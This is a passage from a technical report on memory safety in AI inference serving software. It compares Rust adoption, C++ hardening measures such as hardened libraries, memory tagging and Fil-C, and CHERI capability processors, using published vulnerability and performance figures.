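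Rust code is also younger, and flaws take time to surface. In a simulation based on numbers similar to Android's, Google assumed that a vulnerability survives for 2.5 years on average. At that pace, 1 − e^(−1/2.5), or 33%, of the flaws in one-year-old Rust code would have surfaced, and 55% of the flaws in two-year-old code. The true density of flaws in Rust code could therefore be two or three times the observed density.

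A deliberately harsh estimate combines these doubts. Suppose the C++ baseline is really 100 per million, only a third of the Rust flaws have surfaced, and the observed rate is at the top of the Poisson range. The reduction is then 100 / (1.1 × 3), or about 30-fold.

Google also didn't assign projects or developers to languages at random. According to its 2022 post, the Rust components were low-level ones that would otherwise have been written in C++, which is evidence that Rust didn't get only the easy work. Early adopters may still have been unusually careful programmers working on clean new designs. But to account for a thirtyfold difference, the same people would have had to write C++ with a thirtieth of the usual memory errors. That seems unlikely, so "at least tens of times fewer" is a safe reading of the Android data, while "a thousand times fewer" is possible but unproven.

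The data also help answer the common objection that unsafe blocks bring the old errors back. About 4% of Android's Rust, or roughly 200,000 lines, is inside such blocks. At the historical C++ density, those lines would contain about 200 vulnerabilities. Even with the lower baseline of 100 per million lines and only a third discovered, Google should have found about seven, but it found one. Vander Stoep suggests that the compiler's remaining checks, the habit of wrapping unsafe code in small safe interfaces, and extra scrutiny from reviewers all contribute to the low count.

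Other Rust code has a less impressive record. *Building Sound Evaluation Practices for Rust-Based Security Frameworks* (2026) cites a collection of more than 900 known vulnerabilities in public Rust code, and *RustMizan* (2026) cites earlier studies in which memory and concurrency problems made up almost two-thirds of reported issues. Neither figure is given with a count of lines of code, so they don't contradict Google's vulnerability density. They do suggest that Google's reviewers and testing, as well as the language, contributed to Android's result.

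Even the standard library has had such errors. *Memory Safety Bugs in Rust Standard Library* (Bae, 2026) reports that Microsoft's FORGE Lab used an AI scanner to find several, some of which a program written entirely in safe Rust could trigger. Android's count of one may grow as tools like this improve.

### Why new code comes first

Google's 2024 analysis rests on a regularity in how long vulnerabilities survive. Most of them are in new or recently modified code, and those in code that developers leave alone gradually disappear as people find and fix them. If λ is the average lifetime of a vulnerability and d₀ is the density in new code, the density at age t is

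d(t) = d₀ · e^(−t/λ)

For Android and Google's Chromium browser project, λ is about 2.5 years, so new code has e^(5/2.5), or 7.4, times as many vulnerabilities per line as five-year-old code. A large study of open-source projects by Alexopoulos and colleagues found longer lifetimes, which imply a λ of about 4.1 years and a factor of 3.4.

Google's simulation combines this decay with a code base that doubles every six years. If vulnerabilities enter new code at a constant rate per line, the 21% of lines that are less than two years old contain 64% of the remaining vulnerabilities. When developers gradually switch new code to a safe language over ten years, the number of memory-safety vulnerabilities falls sharply, even though the amount of unsafe code is still growing. Android followed a similar course and did somewhat better than the simulation, which Google attributes partly to its parallel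 work on making the existing C++ safer.

The case against a general rewrite follows from the same formula. Suppose a module costs W to write, and choosing Rust for a new module adds 20% to that cost. For the extra 0.2W, the team avoids all the memory errors it would have put into new C++ code. Rewriting a five-year-old module of the same size costs the full W and removes 3.4 to 7.4 times fewer errors. A dollar spent on using Rust for the new module therefore eliminates 17 to 37 times as many errors as a dollar spent on the rewrite. The 20% is only an illustration, and judging by Google's review and rollback figures, an experienced team might pay nothing extra.

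A rewrite can also introduce flaws that the old code didn't have. Ubuntu has replaced basic commands such as `cp` and `rm` with Rust versions. *Big Rust rewrites of 2026* (Botmonster Tech, 2026) reports 44 security advisories for these tools, none of which concerned a memory error. The Rust compiler guards against memory errors, but the developers still had to get everything else right again.

Google recommends investing in ways to combine Rust with existing C++ rather than replacing everything. It makes exceptions for code that handles hostile input, and Chromium now uses Rust parsers for PNG images, JSON and web fonts. The decay formula gives the average number of flaws per line, but risk also depends on who can reach those lines. A media decoder in an inference server could therefore be worth rewriting at any age, especially if AI tools lower the cost. InfoQ's *Google Rewrites Critical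 C Dependencies to Rust Using AI and Differential Fuzzing* (2026) describes such a port, of the giflib image library.

Serving code has had little time for its vulnerabilities to decline with age. *Keeping vLLM Production Quality* (Luu, 2026) reports that vLLM's developers merged 1,918 commits in June 2026, or 64 a day. Since most of vLLM is Python, the case for Rust applies to its C++ extensions and any new native parser. A team that has to write such a component anyway should write it in Rust.

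### Rust components in serving stacks

Rust has entered the serving stack mainly in its top layers, the routers and web front ends. vLLM's optional Rust front end, first merged in version 0.22.0, adds little memory safety beyond what Python already provided.

A large deployment also has a router, which distributes requests over many copies of the inference server. Where possible, it sends returning users to the machine that already holds their KV cache. It may also split the work between "prefill" machines, which process the prompt, and "decode" machines, which generate the answer. vLLM's Rust router, a modified copy of SGLang's gateway, does both. In a test with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on eight prefill and eight decode instances, it handled 25% more requests per second than llm-d, another routing framework, and twice as many as the standard load balancer in Kubernetes, a cluster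 manager. With the larger DeepSeek V3 model, its throughput was close to llm-d's.

These results don't isolate the effect of Rust. The Kubernetes balancer cannot distinguish prefill from decode machines, so a well-designed Python router would probably have outperformed it too. Anyscale's *High Performance Distributed Inference with Ray Serve LLM*, which uses vLLM's router as a comparison, attributes Ray Serve LLM's gains in throughput and latency to changes in architecture.

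NVIDIA's Dynamo coordinates inference engines across a data centre. NVIDIA's *High Level Architecture* says the company chose Rust for performance-sensitive modules because of its speed, memory safety and concurrency, and Python for parts that users may want to customise. Dynamo works with vLLM, SGLang and TensorRT-LLM, so all the C++ and CUDA in those engines remains. Dynamo's data-transfer library, NIXL, is also C++, according to NVIDIA's *ai dynamo*.

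Writing software in Rust does little to make up for missing security rules, as SGLang shows. Version 1.0.0, released in December 2026, replaced the old gateway with a new Rust router, sgl-router 0.1.0. PyTorchKR's *SGLang v1.0.0 공개* (2026) notes that the new router doesn't support encrypted connections, rate limits or checks of clients' API keys. The release also lacks a fix that blocks private network addresses in media links; developers had merged it only into the main branch. Operators who use this router have to put another program in front of it to authenticate users.

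LiteLLM, a gateway that translates requests for different model providers, is moving to Rust in stages. The first stage moves only the translation of requests and responses, and keeps authentication, rate limits and network traffic in Python. The Rust code must produce the same output as the Python code before the developers switch it on for a provider. This check limits the risk of new logic errors, the main danger in replacing code that was already memory-safe.

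Few projects use Rust deeper in the serving stack. vLLM describes PegaFlow, an external KV cache service with a Rust process that shares GPU memory through CUDA. m0at's *rvLLM* reimplements the whole server in Rust and reports higher speed than Python vLLM for batches of up to 256 on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, though it still has 15 CUDA kernels. Hugging Face's safetensors library, which loads model weights, also uses Rust, but its main security benefit comes from its file format, which, unlike pickle, stores only data.

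| Component | What it replaces | What stays outside Rust |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM front end | Python API server | Python engine, PyTorch, CUDA |
| vLLM Router | general load balancers | the inference servers behind it |
| sgl-router | SGLang's earlier gateway | SGLang's engine |
| Dynamo | new coordination layer | Python modules, NIXL, the engines |
| LiteLLM core | Python translation code | Python proxy and network code |
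| rvLLM | all of vLLM | 15 CUDA kernels |
| safetensors | pickle files for weights | the framework that uses the weights |

Android's version of Linux 6.12 is its first kernel with Rust support enabled and includes its first production Rust driver. Google is also working with the chip designer Arm and the consultancy Collabora on a Rust GPU driver. This Week in Rust (2026) lists an October post by Collabora about bringing Tyr, such a driver for Arm's GPUs, into the main Linux kernel. A separate project, Nova, is for NVIDIA GPUs, but an AI server would benefit from it only if CUDA could run on it, and CUDA currently depends on NVIDIA's own driver.

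The figures for the serving components measure speed and include no defect counts, so the evidence that Rust would make these layers safer has to come from Android.

### Where Rust calls C++ or CUDA

Rust code calls a C++ function through a declaration like this one, for a function that copies KV cache blocks:

```rust
unsafe extern "C" {
    fn copy_blocks(table: *const i32, n: usize, cache: *mut f32);
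}
```

The Rust compiler does not check the declaration against the C++ function. If the function expects 64-bit block numbers, it will read twice as many bytes as the table contains, and neither compiler will report an error. Nothing prevents the function from writing past the end of the cache, and the Rust compiler cannot check whether the C++ code keeps a copy of a pointer and uses it later.

Programmers usually hide such a call inside a safe wrapper, which checks whatever the C++ function assumes:

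```rust
pub fn copy(table: &[i32], cache: &mut Cache) {
    assert!(table.iter()
        .all(|&b| b >= 0 && (b as usize) < cache.num_blocks));
    unsafe { copy_blocks(table.as_ptr(), table.len(), cache.ptr) }
}
```

The wrapper rejects a block number outside the cache, so the rest of the Rust program can't cause that error. A bug inside `copy_blocks` can still cause an overflow.

GPUs add a timing problem because a CUDA kernel launch normally returns before the GPU has finished. Rust's borrows of the table and cache end when `copy` returns, so the caller may free either one while the GPU is still reading it. This causes a use-after-free error even though the program compiled. To prevent it, the wrapper has to either keep both objects alive until the GPU reports completion or wait for the GPU before returning, which wastes time the CPU could have spent preparing the next batch.

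The bounds check adds little run time. With 16 tokens per block, a 100,000-token conversation needs 6,250 blocks, and a modern CPU can compare that many indices with a limit in microseconds, while generating a token with a large model takes milliseconds. If the GPU computes the indices itself, the CPU can check them only after the program copies them back. Compiling Rust for the GPU could put the check inside the kernel.

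Engineering time is likely to be the larger burden. For each C++ function, somebody has to establish which code frees the memory, which threads may call the function and which sizes it accepts, and check again after every upgrade. PyTorch 2.8.0 stopped validating sparse tensors by default, which would have broken a wrapper that relied on the old behaviour. Bae's findings show that experts get such assumptions wrong too. Unsafe code in Rust's standard library relied on other code not to panic (Rust's term for stopping on an error), on users' implementations to be correct, or on the underlying system.

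Tools can generate some of this code. Google has developed Crubit and autocxx to connect Rust and C++, and in 2024 it gave the Rust Foundation $1 million to improve how the two languages work together. That work was still under way in September 2026, according to the Rust Foundation's *Rust/C++ Interop Initiative* (2026). Generated bindings can get types and function names right, but they can't infer a rule that a C++ developer never wrote down.

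A narrow boundary takes less work to check. Inferact's *vllm-frontend-rs*, the original version of vLLM's Rust front end, exchanges messages with the Python engine through ZeroMQ, so its developers have to validate a set of message types instead of wrapping PyTorch's large interface. The extra work of packing and unpacking each message is probably worthwhile for a front end that sends mostly text and token numbers, but an engine that passes large tensors to the GPU at every step needs direct calls, and most of its wrappers would have to contain unsafe code.

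## Measured results of hardening C++ without a rewrite

Much of the C++ in a serving stack is likely to stay C++ for years, because a runtime the size of PyTorch's is too large to port. Measures to make it safer range from a compiler flag that slows programs by a fraction of a percent to a compiler that catches every memory error but makes them about four times slower.

### One bad index in three builds

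Suppose a request handler keeps block numbers in a `std::vector`, the standard resizable array of C++, and a client controls both `i` and `value`:

```cpp
std::vector<int> blocks(4);   // four numbers, 16 bytes
blocks[i] = value;            // i = 6
```

An ordinary optimised build compiles the second line to a single store at the vector's starting address plus 4 × i bytes. With i = 6, the store lands 8 bytes past the end of the vector, where it may overwrite another request's block table or a code pointer, and the program keeps running.

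A hardened standard library compares `i` with the vector's size before the program writes to `blocks[i]`. Here `i` is 6 and the size is 4, so the program stops. The check does not cover `blocks.data()[i]`, which indexes a raw pointer.

Memory tagging puts the check in the processor and leaves the compiled store unchanged. Arm's Memory Tagging Extension (MTE) gives every 16 bytes of memory a 4-bit tag and keeps a copy of the tag in the unused upper bits of each pointer. The allocator might give the vector a tag of 3 and the next allocation a tag of 9. The store then uses a pointer tagged 3 to write to memory tagged 9, and the processor raises a fault. If the allocator always gives neighbouring allocations different tags, MTE will catch every small overflow of this kind.

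A larger index, such as 6,000, reaches an unrelated allocation with an effectively random tag. A 4-bit tag has 16 values, so about 1 such store in 16 goes undetected. The other 15 crash the server, but many servers restart automatically, so the attacker can try again. The chance of at least one success in n independent attempts is 1 − (15/16)ⁿ, which passes 50% at 11 attempts and 95% at 47. An operator who investigates repeated crashes has a good chance of noticing the attack before it succeeds.

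Each check catches errors the other misses. A vector often reserves more memory than it uses. If this one had room for eight numbers and held four, index 6 would fall inside its own allocation, so tagging would allow the store and the hardened library would stop it. Tagging also checks raw pointers, which the hardened library does not.

### Google's rollout of library checks

libc++, the standard library of the LLVM compiler project, has several hardening modes. LLVM recommends "fast mode" for most projects, which adds only security-critical checks that take constant time. Chrome adopted hardened libc++ in 2022, and Google's *Retrofitting spatial safety to hundreds of millions of lines of C++* (2024) describes its extension to the company's servers, including those for Search, Gmail and YouTube.

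Google engineers turned the checks on first in tests, then in pre-production, a few live services, and finally across the fleet over several months. Removing one unnecessary check cut the average slowdown from 0.35% to 0.30%. The rollout exposed more than 1,000 bugs, some over a decade old, and Google expects the checks to prevent 1,000 to 2,000 new ones a year. Segmentation faults, the crashes that occur when a program tries to access memory it isn't allowed to, fell by 30%. The checks also disrupted one exercise by Google's internal attack team and would have blocked an earlier one.

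*C++26 is done!* (Sutter, 2026) quotes the rollout's engineers as reporting that only five services opted out entirely and that programmers bypassed individual checks in just seven places. The quoted article, *Hardening the C++ Standard Library at massive scale* (Dionne, Rebert and colleagues, 2025), argues for starting with the standard library because all other C++ code builds on its types.

The overhead is the most reliable of these numbers because it is averaged over a very large number of services. The crash figure is a little less reliable, because a failed library check usually ends a program with a different signal. Some former segmentation faults may therefore now be recorded as another kind of crash, although Google credits the drop to bug fixes. The two attack exercises are the only direct evidence about attackers. *Safety at Scale* (Yasuda, 2025) reports that hardening found roughly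 1,000 bugs in each stage, including production, so a team that hardened only its test builds would have missed many of them.

The overhead could be even smaller on an inference server. If the CPU spends 2 ms preparing each step, a 0.3% slowdown adds 6 microseconds. A failed check is more disruptive there, because restarting a GPU worker can mean reloading a large model while every tenant waits. That is a good reason to copy Google's gradual rollout.

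Bounds checks address only spatial errors, which accounted for 40% of the memory-safety exploits used in real attacks between 2014 and 2023, according to Google's analysis. A hardened library catches only the spatial errors that occur when code uses the library's own types.

### Checking raw pointers

WebKit, the browser engine behind Safari, goes further by restricting the C++ that programmers can write. *Subsetting and restricting C++ for memory safety*, which Oliver Hunt of Apple presented to the C++ committee in 2026, describes rules that now apply to about 4 million lines. A Clang option, `-Wunsafe-buffer-usage`, makes the build fail when code uses pointer arithmetic or indexes a raw pointer. Programmers have to use containers or spans (pointers that carry a length) instead, so that the hardened library can check each access. The rule covered 94% of the code in less than a year with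 no measurable end-to-end slowdown.

A second WebKit rule bans unsafe casts between types, and a third requires a local owning pointer for any reference-counted object in use. These two rules reached 98% and 90% of the code respectively, each also in under a year, though the ownership rule forced some restructuring. Apple judges that these rules would have prevented most historical WebKit exploits. Hunt gives no engineering hours, so the WebKit results show that a conversion on this scale is possible but not how much work it takes.

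C has no spans, and Clang's `-fbounds-safety` fills the gap with annotations:

```c
void fill(int *__counted_by(n) table, int n);
```

The compiler then checks each access to `table` against `n`. Local pointers need no annotation, because the compiler stores their bounds next to the address. Hunt reports that this approach takes more work to adopt than the C++ rules but has kept attackers from exploiting several known vulnerabilities.

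### Memory released too early

None of these bounds checks stops a program from using memory after releasing it. Run-time protection against that still has several times the overhead of bounds checking, according to Yasuda, so Google tried compile-time annotations. A programmer annotates a function to show that its result refers to one of its arguments, and Clang warns if the result would outlive the argument. Google annotated its core libraries, fixed about 1,000 violations and made the warning a build error.

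Errors involving variables that had gone out of scope fell by about 35% in tests. The annotations would have prevented about 17% of use-after-free errors in production. This low figure makes sense because the analysis in 2025 followed a reference only within a single statement, and many lifetime errors span several functions.

MiraclePtr, Google's smart pointer for Chrome, counts the references to each allocation at run time. If the program frees memory that still has references, the allocator quarantines it until the last reference is gone, so a stale pointer can't reach a new object at the same address. MiraclePtr protects only the pointers that developers have converted. The C++ site wrocpp (2026) lists it among the protections Chrome shipped while the standards committee was still deliberating.

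Hardened allocators need no changes to the program. Some, like the Android allocator that stopped the CrabbyAVIF overflow, put guard pages around large allocations. Apple's allocators group objects by type, which makes it hard for an attacker to place a forged object where an object of another type used to be. Apple's *Memory Integrity Enforcement* reports that these allocators run at least as fast as the ones they replaced, but they separate memory only in 16 KB pages, so objects within one group can still corrupt each other.

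vLLM's video flaw illustrates the limits of guard pages. For a 1920 × 1080 frame, the faulty decoder would have written about 1.6 MB past its buffer, and a guard page would have stopped it. But the attacker chooses the frame size, and allocators generally pack small buffers together without guard pages.

### Control-flow integrity and memory tagging

Control-flow integrity checks that each indirect jump or function return has a legitimate target. Compilers can insert these checks, and Apple's chips have supported them since 2018 through pointer authentication. The processor signs code pointers and verifies the signature before using them. These defences make it harder to run an attacker's code, but they do not detect changes to ordinary data, such as block numbers in the KV cache tables.

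Apple's newest system, Memory Integrity Enforcement, combines the company's typed allocators with an improved version of MTE. It covers the kernel and more than 70 other processes on the iPhone 17. The processor checks tags synchronously, before an access takes effect, which avoids the delay in asynchronous checking during which an attack could succeed.

Tags also have to stay secret, because an attacker who knows them no longer has to guess at 1-in-16 odds. On Google's Pixel phones, researchers discovered the tags through speculative execution, in which a processor runs instructions before it knows whether it needs them. Apple designed its chips so that tags cannot affect speculation. Its attack team worked on the system for five years and could not rebuild any of the earlier exploit chains it tested. Apple calls the performance impact minimal but gives no number, and it devoted chip area,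 speed and memory to achieving that.

Outsiders bypassed this protection within a year. In May 2026 the security company Calif announced the first public exploit of a macOS kernel with the protection switched on, running on a Mac with Apple's M5 chip. One researcher found the bugs on April 25, and the team had a working exploit by May 1. Anthropic's model Mythos Preview helped find the bugs and develop the exploit, but bypassing the new protection took human expertise. The exploit corrupted only data, so it did not need to hijack a jump.

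*Apple MIE Exploitation Challenge* (Blazakis, Dang and Maine, 2026) later explained the two bugs, which Apple has fixed. One made the kernel treat an object as the wrong type, and the other returned memory that the kernel had never filled in. Neither began with an out-of-range index or a freed object, the two errors that tagging catches best. The exploit also starts from an ordinary user account, so an attacker must already have access to the machine. Even so, five days is a short time to get past a defence that took five years to build. Mitigations protect mainly by increasing the effort an attack takes, and AI is reducing that effort.

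Few AI servers could use tagging today in any case. MTE belongs to Arm processors, and many GPU servers have Intel or AMD hosts.

### Fil-C

Fil-C, a compiler by Filip Pizlo, makes existing C and C++ code memory-safe. It gives every pointer a hidden record of the memory that pointer may access. The program cannot alter the record, and the compiler adds a check to every access. According to Fil-C's documentation, freeing an object immediately disables all pointers to it, and a garbage collector reclaims the memory only when no pointers remain. Fil-C therefore catches uses of freed memory that random tags can miss.

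*Fil-C* (Alden, 2025) cites the project's estimate that most programs run about four times slower when compiled with Fil-C, and notes that structures containing pointers take twice the memory. Alden also compiled the Bash shell with Fil-C and noticed no difference in everyday use, because Bash spends most of its time waiting for other programs. Fil-C had one active contributor at the time. The Fil-C website lists CPython, the standard Python interpreter, among the programs that work well.

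All code in a Fil-C process has to be compiled with Fil-C. That rules out GPU workers, since NVIDIA ships much of CUDA's user-space software as precompiled binaries. A video decoder in its own process is a better candidate. If decoding a clip takes 50 ms, Fil-C might raise that to 200 ms, which many services could accept, and nobody would have to rewrite the decoder. FFmpeg's hand-written assembly might have to be removed, which would slow decoding further.

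### The measures compared

| Measure | Errors covered | Measured slowdown | Source changes | Effect on an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardened standard library | bad indices and similar misuse of standard types | 0.3% on average at Google | none beyond fixing exposed bugs | stops the checked errors |
| WebKit's rules | raw pointer indexing, bad casts, some lifetime errors | about 0% | extensive but gradual | stops them in converted code |
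| `-fbounds-safety` | out-of-bounds access in C | no figure from WebKit's developers | annotations on parameters and structures | stops them in annotated code |
| Lifetime annotations | some dangling references | none at run time | annotations in core libraries | removes some bugs before release |
| MiraclePtr | use after free | extra memory and reference counting | new type for each protected pointer | stops reuse through converted pointers |
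| Hardened allocators | large overflows, some use after free | none with Apple's | none | mostly delays |
| Control-flow integrity | hijacked jumps | no figure from Apple | usually none | delays, and misses data-only attacks |
| Memory tagging | overflows between allocations, use after free | "minimal" according to Apple | few or none | delays, with 1 random match in 16 |
| Fil-C | all memory errors | about 4 times slower | few, but all code needs recompiling | stops them |

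### PyTorch, TensorRT-LLM and llama.cpp

Library hardening is opt-in for Clang, GCC and Microsoft's compiler, as wrocpp explains, and enabling it takes one line in a project's build file. A default build of PyTorch, TensorRT-LLM or llama.cpp therefore has the checks only if the project's developers or packagers enabled them. Operators can check by searching the compile commands for `_GLIBCXX_ASSERTIONS` with GCC's library or `_LIBCPP_HARDENING_MODE` with libc++. The compiler builds the checks into each piece of code that uses a container, so a vLLM extension compiled without the flag lacks them even if PyTorch has them.

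How much the flag helps depends on how a program handles its data. PyTorch's C++ core mostly accesses tensor contents through raw pointers, so the flag would probably not have stopped the out-of-bounds write from vLLM's sparse tensors. llama.cpp also passes many buffers in the C style. TensorRT-LLM keeps more of its scheduling and cache bookkeeping in standard containers, so the library can check more of it, but TensorRT-LLM's recorded flaws came from pickle.

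llama.cpp's developers could get more from applying WebKit's bounds rule to the GGUF parser, a small piece of code with a history of repeated flaws. They would have to take each span's length from the memory actually allocated. If the parser used the size declared in the file, an attacker could still supply a false one, and the check would approve the bad access.

For most operators, the hardened library is the obvious first step, because it requires one build flag and a careful rollout. A hardened allocator is a reasonable second step, because operators can often load one into an unmodified program at start-up on Linux. Neither has a published benchmark on an inference server, so a team should measure both on its own workload.

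### The dispute over profiles and Safe C++

C++26, the next version of the standard, includes a hardened library. It standardises the hardened modes that vendors already offer, which become the first use of contracts, a new way to state conditions that code must satisfy (Dargo, 2026, *C++26*). Recompiling as C++26 also means that reading an uninitialised local variable is no longer undefined behaviour, where the standard places no limits on what the program may do. Memory errors are the best-known cause of undefined behaviour.

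Committee members disagree about what should follow. *Safe C++* (Baxter and Mazakas, 2024) proposed adding a memory-safe subset to the language, with a borrow checker like Rust's. Baxter's Circle compiler shows that such a design can work. The committee's safety group did not reach consensus to pursue the proposal. The rival approach, profiles, lets a programmer switch on named sets of rules that reject unsafe operations in otherwise ordinary C++. Its proponents include Bjarne Stroustrup, the creator of C++.

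The case for profiles is that developers can apply them to existing code gradually, much as WebKit did with its own rules. By contrast, old code would need restructuring before it could pass a borrow checker. Yasuda notes how far the checker's rule against changing shared values departs from C++'s design.

In *Should C++ be a memory-safe language?*, Bauman, Doumler and colleagues (2026) reply that profiles and hardening will never guarantee memory safety on their own. A subset that banned every operation capable of undefined behaviour would have to ban dereferencing a pointer, and nobody could write useful programs in it. The language therefore needs new features to replace what the subset removes. They want work on profiles to continue for old code and see a safe subset as valuable mainly for new code.

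Their logical point seems right, but it matters less to a serving team, which can already write new components in Rust. Safe C++ would help most where new code has to call PyTorch constantly and a boundary between two languages adds a lot of overhead.

Profiles are making the most progress for now. *C++26 is done (again)!* (Sutter, 2026) reports that the safety group decided in June 2026 to write a specification for them, intended for C++29. C++26 failed its first approval ballot after five national bodies voted against it, raising objections to contracts for the first time. In November the committee voted 111 to 9, with 8 abstentions, to keep contracts and send out a revised text. Teams don't need to wait for the second ballot because compilers already ship their own hardened libraries.

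## CHERI processors in prototypes and porting studies

CHERI (Capability Hardware Enhanced RISC Instructions) moves the bounds check from the C++ library into the processor. Recompiling a C or C++ program adds the check, which covers raw pointers as well as library containers. Most of the evidence comes from Morello, a prototype processor that Arm developed with the University of Cambridge and the research institute SRI International and delivered in 2021, according to *CHERI under Fault Injection* (2026).

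### What a capability does

An ordinary processor treats a pointer as a plain number, and a program can use any number as a pointer. CHERI replaces pointers with capabilities. (Operating systems such as seL4 use the word for something similar, but their kernels manage capabilities in software.) *Should Your Database Systems Use Hardware-Assisted Memory Safety Extensions in Production?* (Meignan--Masson, Fink and colleagues, 2026) describes a CHERI capability as 128 bits plus a one-bit validity tag. The 128 bits hold an address, the bounds of the memory the pointer may access, and permissions such as reading or writing. The hardware keeps the tag where ordinary instructions cannot set it.

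Take the vector from the previous section, which stores four block numbers in 16 bytes, and a client who supplies the index 6:

1. The allocator returns a capability whose bounds cover bytes 0 to 15.
2. To find `blocks[6]`, the program adds 24 to the address. The bounds stay the same.
3. Before the store, the processor checks the tag, the permissions and the bounds. Bytes 24 to 27 are outside the bounds.
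4. The processor raises an exception instead of writing. The operating system passes this to the program as a signal, which normally ends it.

An attacker can't bypass the check by overwriting the bounds, because writing ordinary data over a capability clears its tag, and the processor won't follow an untagged pointer. A capability's rights can also only shrink, and *PoisonCap* (2026) explains that a program can derive a capability for a smaller range but can never widen it again.

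CHERI still misses some memory errors. It compresses the bounds to fit them into 128 bits, so they can be slightly too wide for large objects unless the allocator adds padding. A program that divides up a large buffer itself has to narrow the capability for each piece, or every piece will carry the bounds of the whole buffer. When a pointer refers to one field of a structure, compilers also don't narrow its bounds to that field by default. Meignan--Masson and colleagues found that CHERI caught every kind of overflow in their tests but did not detect reads of uninitialised memory, which can expose the previous owner's data.

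### Why freed memory needs a sweep

When a program frees an object, any remaining pointer to it still has a valid tag and correct bounds, so the checks above would let the program use that pointer. Copies of the pointer may be anywhere in memory, and CHERI has no central table that lists them.

Revocation prevents a stale pointer from reaching a new object at the same address. The allocator puts freed memory in quarantine instead of reusing it immediately. Privileged software periodically searches for capabilities that point into the quarantine and clears their tags. The allocator reuses the memory only after this sweep. Until then, a stale pointer can still read the old contents.

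CheriBSD, a version of the FreeBSD operating system for CHERI, supports revocation, but Morello Linux does not. Researchers are still working on its overhead. *PICASSO* (2026) proposes a way to extend revocation to millions of allocations, and *FRESCO* (2026) aims at complete temporal safety on larger processors. Security also depends on the memory allocator. *Picking a CHERI Allocator* (2023) tested attacks on allocators ported to Morello and found that all but one of the allocators were vulnerable to some of the attacks.

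### Compartments inside one process

Code on a CHERI processor can access only memory for which it holds a capability or can load one from memory it can already access. A program can use this restriction to divide a single process into compartments.

To contain vLLM's video decoder, developers would start it with capabilities for its own code and stack, the compressed video and an output buffer, and clear all the other registers. An attacker who took over the decoder might learn the address of another tenant's prompt, but could not use an address without a tag to read it. To return its result, the decoder would use a sealed capability, which it cannot read through or alter. Jumping to this capability unseals it and starts the receiving compartment at a fixed entry point, so the decoder can't jump into the middle of a privileged function. The operating system would also have to restrict the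 decoder's system calls, because the decoder could otherwise open files by name.

Metzger, Markettos and colleagues (2025) tried compartments on the GPU driver, an important part of the serving stack. Isolation with compartments slowed compute workloads by 6% on average and graphics workloads by 5%. The worst compute workload slowed by 36.6%. Isolation with separate address spaces slowed graphics workloads by 5.5%, so compartments made little difference there. Ordinary processes already offer this kind of isolation on existing hardware, so a team that wants to contain a decoder doesn't need to wait for CHERI.

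### The proof about Morello's instruction set

Compartments depend on the rule that rights can only shrink, and a single faulty instruction could break it. In *Early performance results from the prototype Morello microarchitecture*, Watson, Clarke and colleagues (2023) cite a machine-checked proof that Morello's instruction-set specification preserves key security properties for any sequence of instructions, including machine code that an attacker wrote by hand. The central property is that running code cannot gain more authority than its reachable capabilities already grant until it passes control to the operating system or another compartment through a permitted entry point.

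The proof covers the specification of what each instruction does. It does not show that Arm's circuits follow the specification, that compilers and allocators set the right bounds, or that the operating system gives each compartment the right capabilities. The circuits, compilers, allocators and operating system therefore remain in the trusted computing base. The proof also does not cover timing, and two variants of Spectre, an attack that leaks data through speculative execution, work on Morello. *A Security Analysis of CheriBSD and Morello Linux* (2026) cites a second proof, Morello-Cerise (2025), which concerns encapsulation, the protection of one component's private data from other code.

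### Separating the causes of Morello's slowdown

Arm had only 12 months to add CHERI to an existing processor design, so both capabilities and the rushed schedule affected Morello's speed. To separate the two effects, Watson and colleagues ran seven programs from SPECint 2006, a standard benchmark suite, on modified versions of the design. They used reprogrammable chips and removed one cause of delay at a time.

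| Configuration | Average slowdown |
|---|---|
| Morello as built, every pointer a capability | 28.01% |
| also avoiding a weakness in branch prediction | 14.97% |
| also removing a stall when the processor stores a capability | 7.40% |
| also enlarging the queue for pending stores | 5.70% |
| ordinary code with pointers padded to 128 bits | 1.8% to 3.0% |

A branch predictor guesses where the program will jump next, but Morello's does not predict the bounds that come with the new address, so the processor often has to wait at function calls and returns. The last row is an estimate of the unavoidable slowdown, which comes from moving larger pointers through memory. This is 6% to 11% of the slowdown on the original chip.

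That estimate is probably optimistic for a complete system. The seven programs are ones that ran on CHERI without source changes. The code in the middle rows relaxes some protection of jumps to imitate a better predictor, and the code in the last row performs no capability checks. The authors' projection of 2% to 3% covers spatial safety and pointer integrity, so revocation would add to it. Schmitz, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *TechReport*, still describe CHERI's effect on performance as understudied, and built a simulator to help study it.

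An average also hides large differences between programs. *Sweet or Sour CHERI* (Sun, Singer and Wang, 2025) measured 20 workloads on a Morello board, including llama.cpp running a 7-billion-parameter model on the CPU.

| Program | Slowdown | Share of memory traffic that is capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| llama.cpp, generating text | 1.3% | 0.3% |
| leela, a Go-playing program | 23% | 35% |
| SQLite, a database | 61% | 49% |
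| xalancbmk, which transforms XML | 104% | 72% |
| QuickJS, a JavaScript interpreter | 166% | 60% |

llama.cpp spends nearly all its time reading long arrays of numbers, which stay the same size under CHERI. An interpreter mostly follows pointers from one small object to another, and twice as much pointer data has to fit into the same caches.

CHERI's overhead can depend as much on the workload as on the program. Meignan--Masson and colleagues measured no significant slowdown for SQLite on a transaction benchmark written in Python, while LevelDB, a key-value store, ran 53% slower on average. Memory use rose by up to 66% in LevelDB and Redis, another key-value store, but hardly at all in SQLite, whose indexes consist mostly of integers. In AI serving software, model weights and the KV cache would not grow, but Python objects would.

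### Lines changed and ports that failed

Most C and C++ code compiles for CHERI unchanged. A typical exception is code that stores a pointer in an ordinary integer:

```c
unsigned long n = (unsigned long) block;  // keeps only the address
*(int *) n = 7;                           // no valid tag, so this stops
```

Declaring `n` as `uintptr_t`, the standard integer type for holding pointers, fixes this because CHERI compilers make that type wide enough to keep the bounds and the tag. Other code assumes that a pointer takes exactly 8 bytes or stores data in a pointer's unused bits.

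Meignan--Masson and colleagues counted the lines they changed in six databases:

| Database | Lines of C and C++ | Lines added for CHERI | Added per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redis | 281,000 | 140 | 498 |
| LevelDB | 93,000 | 12 | 129 |
| SQLite | 404,000 | 35 | 87 |
| LadyBugDB | 370,000 | 55 | 149 |
| DuckDB | 986,000 | only simple queries worked | – |
| MySQL | 4,070,000 | port not possible | – |

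At these rates, PyTorch's 2.4 million lines would need between about 200 and 1,200 new lines. But the two databases whose ports failed contain 81% of the code in the table, so the successful ports may be a poor guide to something as large as PyTorch. The MySQL port failed because the team found no capability version of OpenSSL, the encryption library MySQL uses. They also couldn't get C++ exceptions to work, and PyTorch relies on exceptions to report errors.

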